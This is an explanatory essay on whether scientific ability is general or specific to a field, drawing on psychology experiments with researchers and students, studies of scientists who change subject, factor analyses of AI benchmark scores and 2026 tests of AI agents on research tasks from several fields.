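| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Students, higher maths | Students, lower maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Mentioned a theory while designing any experiment | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Rate of breaking general rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
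| Ran an experiment whose scores were all above 90% or all below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

All the researchers designed their experiments to test the theories, and chose values far enough apart to show a difference. They rarely mistook random variation for a real effect. They all based their conclusions at least partly on the results, whereas over a third of the students justified a conclusion about at least one theory entirely from their own opinions or experience. The researchers were also much better than the students at noticing interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, spacing had no effect when the memory test involved completing words from their first few letters.

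Only the specialists consistently had certain other skills. They knew that results about memory often depend on the type of test, so they were more likely to vary it. They always chose a delay before the test in the same range as the gaps between sessions, where the second theory makes its most important predictions. They ran fewer but more complicated experiments. All of them rejected the first theory, while far fewer people in the other groups did. The students were more likely than the researchers to accept the second theory, which was closer to the computer's model. The researchers had noticed that it couldn't explain the word-completion result.

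Schunn and Anderson concluded that expertise in science includes many skills that are not specific to a field. They thought fairly general programs could automate substantial parts of scientific reasoning. On ten general measures combined, the two groups of researchers they tested were about equal and far ahead of the students. The two groups of students differed in mathematical ability but scored almost the same, so mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the researchers' lead.

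The samples were very small, though. If a fifth of all social and developmental psychologists lacked some general skill, the chance that six picked at random would all have it is

$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

so six successes don't show that the skill is universal. The 17% in the table is one person. The comparison also can't show that a career in research taught the professors these skills, because people who already had them may have been more likely to become professors.

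The computer also did some of the specialists' work for every participant. Schunn and Anderson chose a problem free of jargon and put six variables on the screen, taken from experiments that people had designed on paper in a pilot study. A social psychologist starting with a blank sheet of paper might not have thought of varying the type of test. Critics made the same objection to BACON, because its programmers supplied the right columns of data.

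### How far the skills reach

All ten researchers were psychologists. Schunn and Anderson argue that cognitive and social psychologists are more like researchers from separate fields than a physicist might think, because they attend different conferences, publish in different core journals and use many different methods. That is a fair point, but the two groups also use many of the same statistical methods, and neither has to maintain equipment such as lasers.

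Schunn and Anderson also describe two earlier experiments, with wider and narrower gaps in expertise. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would increase crop production if they ran the Soviet ministry of agriculture. Political scientists, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. Only the specialists on the Soviet Union supported theirs with long arguments. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates, and both quickly proposed long lists of concrete solutions.

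In 1993 Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in the senses and used the same heuristics, such as running through the study in their heads. But other specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much lower. Those designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

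So skills seem to carry over well, though not completely, within psychology, and not at all from chemistry to Soviet farming. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because planning a country's harvests isn't much like doing science. Schunn and Anderson also point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. You can't think through the effects of a policy on collective farms if you don't know how collective farms work. Believers in one general ability and believers in many skills would both expect the chemists to do badly at first. They would disagree about how the chemists would compare with beginners after both had spent a year reading the same books on Soviet agriculture, and Voss's experiment didn't include that comparison.

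Heather King (2011), an education researcher, summarised a study in which students who knew little about a subject made hypotheses and ran experiments much as more expert groups did, but their lack of knowledge showed when they had to develop and test models. Schunn and Anderson, by contrast, found that students were poor at experimenting itself, so how far general skills suffice without specialist knowledge probably depends on the task.

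### Teaching people to change one thing at a time

Professors differ from students in so many ways that a better test is to teach people a single skill and see where else they use it. Researchers have done this most often with the control-of-variables strategy. To find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll further, you change the slope and keep the ball, the surface and the starting point the same. If you also change the ball, you can't tell which change affected the distance.

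Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, studied 87 children aged 7 to 10. Children who received explicit training, along with questions that prompted them to explain their reasoning, learned to control variables by changing one factor at a time, and they used this strategy on new problems. The questions alone didn't help. The older children seemed better at applying the strategy to problems less like those in the training.

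Many other researchers have run similar studies. Schwichow, Croker and colleagues (2016), in *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy*, combined 72 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, covering 5,355 students aged 6 to 24. They measured the effect of training as a standardised difference, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{untrained}}}{s}$$

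where the *M*s are the average scores of the two groups and *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group. The average effect was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.69. If untrained students average 50 points with a spread of 20, trained ones would average about 62. The average trained student would do better than about 73% of untrained ones, if the scores follow a bell curve.

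If the skill were tied to the material students learned it on, the effect should shrink when the test used different material. John Ross's 1988 meta-analysis did find larger effects when the test used the same tasks as the lesson, but a later one by Schwichow and colleagues found no significant difference. The later result looks like good evidence that a scientific skill can be general.

However, the "different" material was still not very different. Every study used at least some school science, so a student might have trained on springs and been tested on bouncing balls. In 87% of the comparisons, students took the test on the last day of training or the day after. Schwichow and colleagues also suggest that students already have some sense of a fair comparison and need reminding to use it more than they need to learn it. They found no sign that the effect depended on the student's age or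 on the length of the training, which ranged from 25 minutes to 35 hours. That fits their suggestion, though the longer courses usually taught other things too. If they are right, many of the studies prompted a general skill that people already had, and are weak evidence about how a new skill learned in one science transfers to another.

People also don't use the strategy everywhere once they have it. Schwichow and colleagues cite several studies in which students, and even some adults, did poorly when the material conflicted with what they already believed. For example, someone who is sure that heavy balls roll further may not bother to keep the slope the same when comparing heavy and light balls.

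Changing one thing at a time can also mislead a careful experimenter. Suppose 5% of tadpoles die in clean water, 5% die when a fungus is added, 5% die when a weedkiller is added, and 60% die when both are added. An ecologist who tests the fungus and the weedkiller separately will conclude that both are harmless. She needs to try all four combinations. With ten possible causes, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so she has to know which causes are likely to interact. Schunn and Anderson found that this was one of the things specialists knew and other researchers didn't. Kuhn, Iordanou and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond control of variables*, argue that students also have to learn to coordinate the effects of several causes and to understand that people construct scientific knowledge and don't just discover it.

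### One ability or several on the tests

A total score on a test of scientific reasoning represents reasoning as one quantity, but designing a fair experiment, reading a table and drawing a conclusion may be separate abilities. Psychologists usually investigate this with factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of dimensions that could account for the correlations between scores.

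The training studies give some reason for doubt, because the measured effect depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | Average effect of training |
|---|---|
| Experiments with real equipment | 0.74 |
| Written answers | 0.65 |
| Multiple choice | 0.52 |
| Experiments on a computer | 0.42 |

Schwichow and colleagues say that tests in different formats may not measure the same underlying ability. They also offer a simpler explanation. An untrained student may recognise the right experiment in a multiple-choice list, whereas a student facing a table of equipment has to think of it. The equipment test would then be a more sensitive measure of the same ability. Their averages mostly come from different students in different studies, so they can't show which explanation is right. That would require giving the same people several tests.

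Even then, the correlations are easy to misread, since short tests are noisy. If two tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, meaning the correlations each would have with an equivalent version of itself, the correlation between the underlying abilities is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

Suppose a test of designing experiments and a test of interpreting them correlate at only 0.5, and each has a reliability of 0.6. Correcting for measurement error gives a correlation of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, so two apparently separate skills may be nearly the same. But differences in schooling could make several skills look like one, because children at better schools will probably do better at everything on the test. And finding a single dimension among ten-year-olds wouldn't tell us much about working chemists and ecologists, whose specialised training may have made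 their skills less correlated.

### Scientists who change subject

Careers provide a test on a much larger scale, with real research instead of toys and ramps. Ryan Hill and colleagues published the largest study of this kind, *The pivot penalty in research*, in Nature in 2025. They drew on 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. For papers, they measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals that a new paper cited with those that the author's earlier papers cited. If **a** lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal, and **b** does the same for the new one, the size of the pivot is

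$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

A researcher's pivot is 0 if a new paper cites the same mix of journals as the researcher's earlier papers, and 1 if they have no cited journal in common. Suppose there are only three journals. An ecologist's earlier papers cited an ecology journal 80 times and a statistics journal 20 times, and her new paper cites them 20 times each and a virology journal 60 times. Her pivot is 1 − 2,000 / (82.5 × 66.3), or about 0.63.

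The further researchers moved from their previous research, the less impact their work had. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reports that papers by scientists who switched to Covid-19 were 61% less likely to be in the top 5% by citations than similar papers of the time by scientists who hadn't switched. Covid-19 papers tended to appear in better journals because interest was so high, but this didn't make up for the penalty. Hill and colleagues found the penalty in every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over time.

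Scientists who change field may get fewer citations because they lack the skills or knowledge that the new field requires, and so write worse papers. But good papers may also get few citations, because readers don't know the author's name or because the author has lost the colleagues who used to comment on drafts, suggest topics and spread the word. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) takes this second view, and says the citation penalty for changing field supports the "cynical idea" that networks and pedigree determine who gets recognition. It also mentions people who moved very successfully, such as the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who published a famous book about the nature of life in 1944.

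Reputation probably doesn't fully explain the penalty. It appears very early in careers, when researchers have little reputation to lose, and Hill and colleagues also found that larger pivots had less impact in the market, where academic fame should matter less. Papers further from their authors' earlier work also drew less on established combinations of knowledge. This suggests newcomers don't know their new field very well, although referees' dislike of unfamiliar combinations could also lead to low citations.

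In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version asks whether the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could also explain the result. A paper that takes a field in an unfamiliar direction might collect its citations later, so an early count would underrate it. The reviewer also questions measuring distance by journals rather than fields, a choice that matters a good deal for whether science is unified. A statistician who switches from estimating the survival of frogs to that of hospital patients will cite almost entirely new journals while using much the same technique. Hill's measure would record a huge move, although on Ruphy's view of shared styles of reasoning she has hardly moved.

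Scientists also choose whether to change subject, and those whose work is going badly may be more likely to do so. Martialay's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes a separate study of careers, which found that few scientists leave their original focus and that those who do leave it gradually. Very large pivots are therefore unusual, and perhaps the people who make them are too. The pandemic provides a useful comparison because it drew in scientists who had no other reason to change subject. Their work showed the penalty too, though many of them were probably working in a hurry.

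Even if the whole penalty for changing fields came from missing skills, it would not show that scientific ability is specific to a field. Suppose an excellent researcher has a 10% chance of a hit in her own field and a 4% chance in a new one, while an average researcher has a 5% chance and a 2% chance. Both lose 60% by moving, but the excellent researcher is still twice as good as the average one in both fields. We would expect this if there were one general ability on top of a lot of field-specific knowledge. To rule that out, we would need to know whether the best people in one field do better than others who move to the same new field, and an average penalty doesn't measure this.

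The penalty also compares newcomers with people who stayed in their field, so it doesn't show how much less training a chemist needs to take up ecology than a beginner does.

### What a machine would and would not lack

Lack of time to read is much of what holds back a scientist in a new field. The memory specialists knew that results depend on the type of test. This was in the published literature, but a social psychologist had little reason to have read it. A language model may well have read it. The model also has no reputation or colleagues to leave behind in an old field, so the size of the human pivot penalty is a poor guide to how much a machine would lose by changing subject.

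Schraagen's result is harder to set aside. His outsiders designed logical studies that wouldn't have worked, and knowledge of what works in practice is often tacit or unpublished. A model trained on every published design could therefore produce similarly logical but unworkable designs in every field. We can't tell from career data how much of the penalty for changing fields comes from missing facts and how much from missing practical know-how, because people who change fields usually lack both.

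## Statistical evidence for a general factor in AI test scores

Schunn and Anderson based their conclusions on ten professors. AI models are much easier to study in large numbers, because anyone can give dozens of them the same questions, and public leaderboards list scores for thousands. Researchers have used these scores to look for a general factor, a single variable that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. If general scientific capability is one ability, there should be such a factor, because a model that is better at chemistry should also tend to be better at ecology. Researchers have found one nearly every time they looked, but they disagree about what causes it.

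### From a table of scores to one component

Suppose four models take a chemistry test and an ecology test. The tests have different scales, so a statistician standardises the scores on each test by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

| Model | Chemistry | Ecology | Chemistry, standardised | Ecology, standardised | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.07 | −1.70 |
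| B | 50 | 14 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 0.45 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 2.08 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the standardised columns that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. For two positively correlated tests the weights are equal, so the first component is the sum of the two columns divided by √2. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The tests correlate at 0.84, which gives the component a variance of 1 + 0.84 = 1.84, or 92% of the total variance among the models.

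All four models are bad at ecology, but the correlation and the component would be exactly the same if each had scored 50 points more there. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so a group of models could show a very strong general factor even if they all did very well in chemistry and very badly in ecology.

If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the weights are again equal. The sum of the standardised scores has a variance of *k*, plus *r* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by √*k* divides its variance by *k*, and the total variance of the table is *k*, so the first component's share is

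$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first principal component would explain 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%, if twelve tests were uncorrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. This share also depends on the number of tests. When every pair correlates at 0.5, it is 62.5% for four tests and 54% for twelve, so shares from small and large sets of tests aren't directly comparable.

Psychologists often prefer factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each, including measurement error:

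$$z_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

Here *z*ⱼ is a model's standardised score on test *j*, *g* is its level of the general factor, the loading *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e*ⱼ is everything else. If the tests have only *g* in common, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers can add more factors, so they have to decide how many to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in nearly all random tables of the same size.

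### How strong the general factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. When people take varied tests of mental ability, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%.

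The researchers expected four narrower abilities beneath a general one, but that model didn't fit the data, and neither did a single factor alone. The model that fit had a general factor, a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests, which the researchers added after looking at the correlations. They had also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test.

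More recent models show much the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses leaderboard scores from 6 July 2026 on 12 tests, all run by Artificial Analysis with the same procedure. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, but the main results depend on the 96 that had scores on all 12 tests. The average rank correlation, which compares how two tests rank the models, was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula gives, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

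The research group Epoch AI sorted its tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. (One paragraph on Epoch's page reverses these figures, but that doesn't fit the page's statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

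None of these categories is a science. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 4,272 models and 56 subjects, from college physics to professional law, taken from a large multiple-choice examination called MMLU. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916, so a model that scored higher than others in physics usually scored higher in law as well.

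But members of the public made about 98% of these models, mostly by adjusting a few closely related ones. Suppose a hundred people each adjust the same two models, one of which is larger and scores higher in every subject. Physics and law scores will be very highly correlated across the two hundred results because of the difference between the two original models.

### Release dates and model size

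Models have been improving at almost everything, so two tests can correlate just because newer models do better on both. If release date accounts for shares *R*₁² and *R*₂² of the variance in two tests' scores, and the scores have nothing else in common, they will correlate at *R*₁*R*₂.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that release date accounted for 47% of the variance in models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This shared time trend alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, between the two tests. Nineteen models had scores on both of these tests and on three others, covering general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend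 from each test, the first component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation between tests was 0.71, so the time trend explains only part of the general factor.

Zhu made a similar adjustment, having predicted in advance that the first factor's share of the variance the tests have in common would fall by at least 15 percentage points in a three-factor analysis. It fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met. The exact threshold hardly matters, because the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

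Subtracting the time trend also removes part of what the researchers are looking for if developers have been raising a real general ability year after year. Zhu accepts that the trend contains real progress.

Model size causes similar problems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, but Kearns took it to be mostly a stand-in for size. When the analysis included size, this factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

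However, Kearns had also rescaled the scores for that analysis, so that going from 98% to 99% correct counted for much more than going from 50% to 51%. Another version, which used the rescaled scores but left out size, gave three factors with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The number of abilities that such an analysis finds can depend on the scale used for the scores.

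Another way to remove the time trend is to compare only models from about the same time. Krakauer did this for four tests, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

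Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to companies diverging in how they improved their models. At first they all built larger models and trained them on more data, but later some began to build models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

That is plausible, but the last period has only four models. With so few, unrelated tests can easily appear to correlate. If four models took four tests that had nothing in common, the first component would still account for more than half of the variance on average. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test. Some of the decline also has a simpler explanation. When nearly every model gets over 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer says several of these tests were reaching that point.

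### Looking for a second factor

Parallel analysis found one factor in Zhu's data, but it could easily have missed a real, modest second ability. The first component left only about 21% of the total variance unexplained, and a second component had to account for about 13% of the total, nearly two-thirds of what remained, to count as a factor.

Zhu therefore also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number. Zhu hid one test and summarised each model's other eleven scores, either as a simple average or as three factors. Zhu then used some of the models to estimate how the summary relates to the hidden test, and predicted the hidden scores of the rest. Zhu was mainly interested in four tests of paid work, such as handling bank customers' requests. With linear prediction methods, the average accounted for 77.1% of the variance in scores on these tests and the three factors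 for 80.8%. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight tests. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors. However, the tree methods predicted the work tests less well than the linear methods with either summary, perhaps because 96 models are too few for them.

So there seems to be some structure beyond a single ability, although it adds only a few percentage points. Four of Zhu's tests involve science. GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer also used, consists of questions with short answers. SciCode consists of programming problems from research, and CritPt of research-level physics problems. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects, including the sciences. Zhu extracted three factors after adjusting for release date, and the loadings were:

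| Test | Factor for work tasks | Factor for academic knowledge | Factor for physics and hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| SciCode | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Taken at face value, this means that answering science questions and solving research problems in physics are different abilities, though the two factors correlate at 0.72. But a factor that depends almost entirely on one test may reflect little more than scores on that test. Most models also scored close to zero on CritPt, so the differences in scores come mainly from a few strong models. Zhu calls this analysis exploratory, since none of the rules for choosing the number of factors gave three.

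Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a first component that accounts for about half the variance in its data and a smaller second component of a different kind. When there are many tests, the first component's share of the variance is close to the average correlation between tests, so this suggests an average correlation of about 0.5, similar to that among people's test scores. The analysis filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

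The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer over many steps but comparatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch's author therefore named it "Claudiness" and thinks Anthropic made its models this way on purpose.

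Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the first component and checking which tests still correlated. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond went together, as did school arithmetic and programming, while arithmetic and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But negative correlations are bound to appear here. With nearly equal weights, subtracting the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average, so a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If some are above its average, others have to be below. When *k* sets of scores with equal variance add up to zero, their average correlation is

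$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated may still reflect real groupings, but the negative average is no sign of a trade-off.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. They chose one general factor plus a separate factor for each test, which predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. Separate factors with no general factor predicted those answers almost as well, probably because a model's other answers on the same test already predict them well. The general factor was needed mainly to explain why the tests correlate.

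These analyses mostly cover written tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 standard tests. The researchers then gave ten models three adapted psychological tests. The models' average on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on the standard tests. But scores on a set of picture puzzles, which required completing a visual pattern, correlated with the standard-test average at only 0.09. With ten models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the general factor might not extend to pictures. That would matter at the ponds, where much of the evidence comes from cameras and satellites.

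### How many skills can look like one ability

Even a perfectly clean general factor wouldn't show that there is a general ability. Krakauer mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of skills, even when the skills are unrelated.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills, and a model's level in one tells you nothing about its level in any other. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a model's score is the sum of its levels in those 500 skills. Two tests will have about 250 skills in common. If each skill has a variance of 1, the scores on each test have a variance of 500, and their covariance, the part they share, is 250. The correlation is therefore

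$$\frac{250}{\sqrt{500 \times 500}} = 0.5$$

and the first component for twelve such tests accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or about 54% of the variance. There is no general ability in this example, but the general factor is slightly stronger than the one psychologists find in people.

A single ability on which every test has a loading of √0.5, or 0.71, would produce almost the same correlations. Variation in the overlaps between the random halves changes the correlations by about 0.02, but with 96 models the uncertainty in a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.08, so nobody could tell the two explanations apart from a table like Zhu's.

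If each test draws on a share *p* of the skills, the correlation is *p*. To reach Zhu's average of 0.79, every test would have to use 79% of the skills. That is a large share, but written tests for language models have a lot in common, since the model always has to understand English, follow instructions about the form of the answer and keep track of a long argument. The higher the overlap, the less it matters in practice whether we call the result one ability or many shared skills.

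The two accounts predict different effects of training. In the example with random halves, suppose chemistry training raises 100 of the 500 skills that the chemistry test uses by one unit each. The chemistry score goes up by 100 and the ecology score by about 50, because ecology uses about half of the improved skills. If there is one ability and training raises it, both scores should go up equally. We can't tell which happens from existing models, because nobody has varied their training one subject at a time.

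Test scores can also correlate without any shared skills. Suppose ten companies with different budgets each trained separate networks for chess and Go, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. The companies with more money would have better programs for both games, so a table of their scores in the two games would show a strong general factor, though no chess program could play Go. Similarly, a developer with a large budget can buy more training data in both chemistry and ecology.

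In Epoch's terms, these possibilities are the "deep" world, in which improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything, and the "contingent" world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately and do so for all of them. Test scores would look roughly the same in both. Early language models are evidence for the deep world, because learning to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised data may be stronger evidence, since they would hardly need it if learning one thing improved everything else. But they might buy the data to improve particular skills and find that it helps with other tasks too.

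Ilić and Gignac similarly cannot tell whether their factor represents something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned.

The general factor is evidence against the idea that scores in one field do not predict scores in another. But under the many-skills interpretation, scores need to be unrelated only among models with the same amount of training in ecology, and developers rarely publish that amount.

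### Examination questions and research

The sets of tests that researchers have analysed contain less science than the phrase "general capability" might suggest.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor | Tests of science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Health and medicine, but no physics or chemistry |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | GPQA Diamond, and some subjects in MMLU |
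| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | GPQA Diamond, SciCode, CritPt, part of Humanity's Last Exam |

The percentages come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. The studies are also not fully independent. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, Xie and colleagues, and Hardy and colleagues all took their scores from Hugging Face leaderboards, and Zhu used Artificial Analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. If something about how either site runs its tests makes scores correlate, the studies that used that site will share the flaw.

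Only Xie and colleagues separated many scientific subjects, and their questions are all multiple-choice, so a model that is good at eliminating wrong options will gain marks in every subject. CritPt and SciCode are closer to research, but in both somebody else has already chosen the problem, decided what would count as a solution and checked that one exists. The chemistry system at the ponds would have to do all of that for itself.

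Examination scores may also reward the kind of fluency that let Collins pass for a gravitational-wave physicist. If so, a strong general factor in these scores would show that models differ in how much they know about the sciences rather than in how well they do science. The two may go together, but none of these studies compared examination scores with a measure of the same models' research. To find out whether research ability is general, researchers have to give AI agents research tasks in several fields and see whether the same agents do well in each.

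## Experiments with AI agents across scientific fields

An AI agent is a base model with a scaffold that lets it run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. Researchers can give an agent a research task instead of an exam question. In 2026 several groups gave the same agents research tasks in many fields, and those that compared scores by field found large differences. Most of these differences are weak evidence about whether research ability is general, because a field can be harder for every agent.

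### Harder fields and swapped strengths

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 research problems in chemistry and 100 in ecology. The table shows two possible results.

| Result | Agent | Chemistry problems solved | Ecology problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology is harder for both | A | 80 | 40 |
| | B | 60 | 20 |
| Strengths swap | A | 80 | 20 |
| | B | 60 | 40 |

Either way, the agents solve 70 chemistry problems and 30 ecology problems on average, so a chart of average scores by field would look the same. If ecology is simply harder, A is 20 problems ahead in both fields, and someone who knew only the chemistry scores would rightly choose A to study the ponds. If strengths swap, the chemistry scores would lead them to the wrong agent. The size of the swap is A's lead in chemistry minus its lead in ecology:

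$$(80-60)-(20-40) = 40$$

It is zero when ecology is equally harder for both.

Differences in scores between fields are evidence of separate abilities only if the agents' ranking changes from one field to another. If every agent scores lower in ecology, for example, the problems there may be harder, the task writers may have set a higher pass mark, or every developer may have trained its models on less ecology. Each of these explanations is consistent with a single general ability.

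Swaps also happen by luck. If each field has only five problems, and both agents have a 50% chance of solving each one, the chance error in a single score is √(0.25/5), or about 22 percentage points. The swap combines four scores, so its chance error is twice as large, about 45 points, and a swap of 40 points could easily be luck. Many of the fields in the studies below have between four and fifteen tasks.

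### Competing with published methods

Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, started from about 5,500 articles in ten journals of the Nature family and turned 90 of them into tasks. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It then has four hours, and usually a graphics processor, to do as well as the paper did. It cannot search the web. Its score is the gap between its result and the published one:

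$$g = \pm\,\frac{m - m_{\text{paper}}}{|m_{\text{paper}}|}$$

Here *m* is the agent's result, and the sign is plus if higher is better and minus if lower is better. If a paper's predictions had an average error of 0.50 and the agent's had 0.45, *g* is +0.1. The agent matches the paper if *g* is at least zero. The best of twelve agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, matched the paper on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than a tenth on 17.8%.

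The match rate depended heavily on the field.

| Domain | Tasks | Median match rate of ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of the molecules in cells) | 31 | 35.5% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% |

Wang and colleagues ranked the domains separately for each of these ten agents and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlations ran from 0.71 to 1.00, so the agents tended to do well and badly in the same domains. This suggests that some domains were harder for the agents in general, but it does not show whether different domains require separate abilities. Because the agents were competing with published papers, a low match rate may also mean that the human researchers in that domain had done unusually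 well, even if the domain is not hard in itself. The easiest domain has only five tasks, and ten of the twelve agents matched exactly three of them.

It is more useful to ask whether the agents that did well in one domain also did well in the others. The match rates of all twelve agents give these correlations between domains, leaving out relational reasoning because the agents hardly differed there:

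| | Cellular omics | Protein biology | Physical modelling | Molecular design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein biology | 0.79 | | | |
| Physical modelling | 0.78 | 0.77 | | |
| Molecular design | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | |
| Biomedical modelling | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

All ten correlations are positive, and they average 0.52. That is lower than the average among written tests for language models but similar to the average among mental tests given to people. Each figure is rough because it is based on twelve agents. Including the weakest agent also raises some of the correlations, and without it the one between protein biology and cellular omics falls from 0.79 to 0.67.

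The scores in biomedical modelling, the apparent exception, are probably too noisy to correlate with anything. The agents matched between one and five of its 14 papers, about the spread that luck would produce if they were all equally good. The apparent swaps in which agent does better are just as uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 matched five papers in molecular design and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched two, while in biomedical modelling GPT-5.5 matched five and Opus matched three. The two gaps add up to only five papers, though the pattern resembles the lower half of the table of agents A and B.

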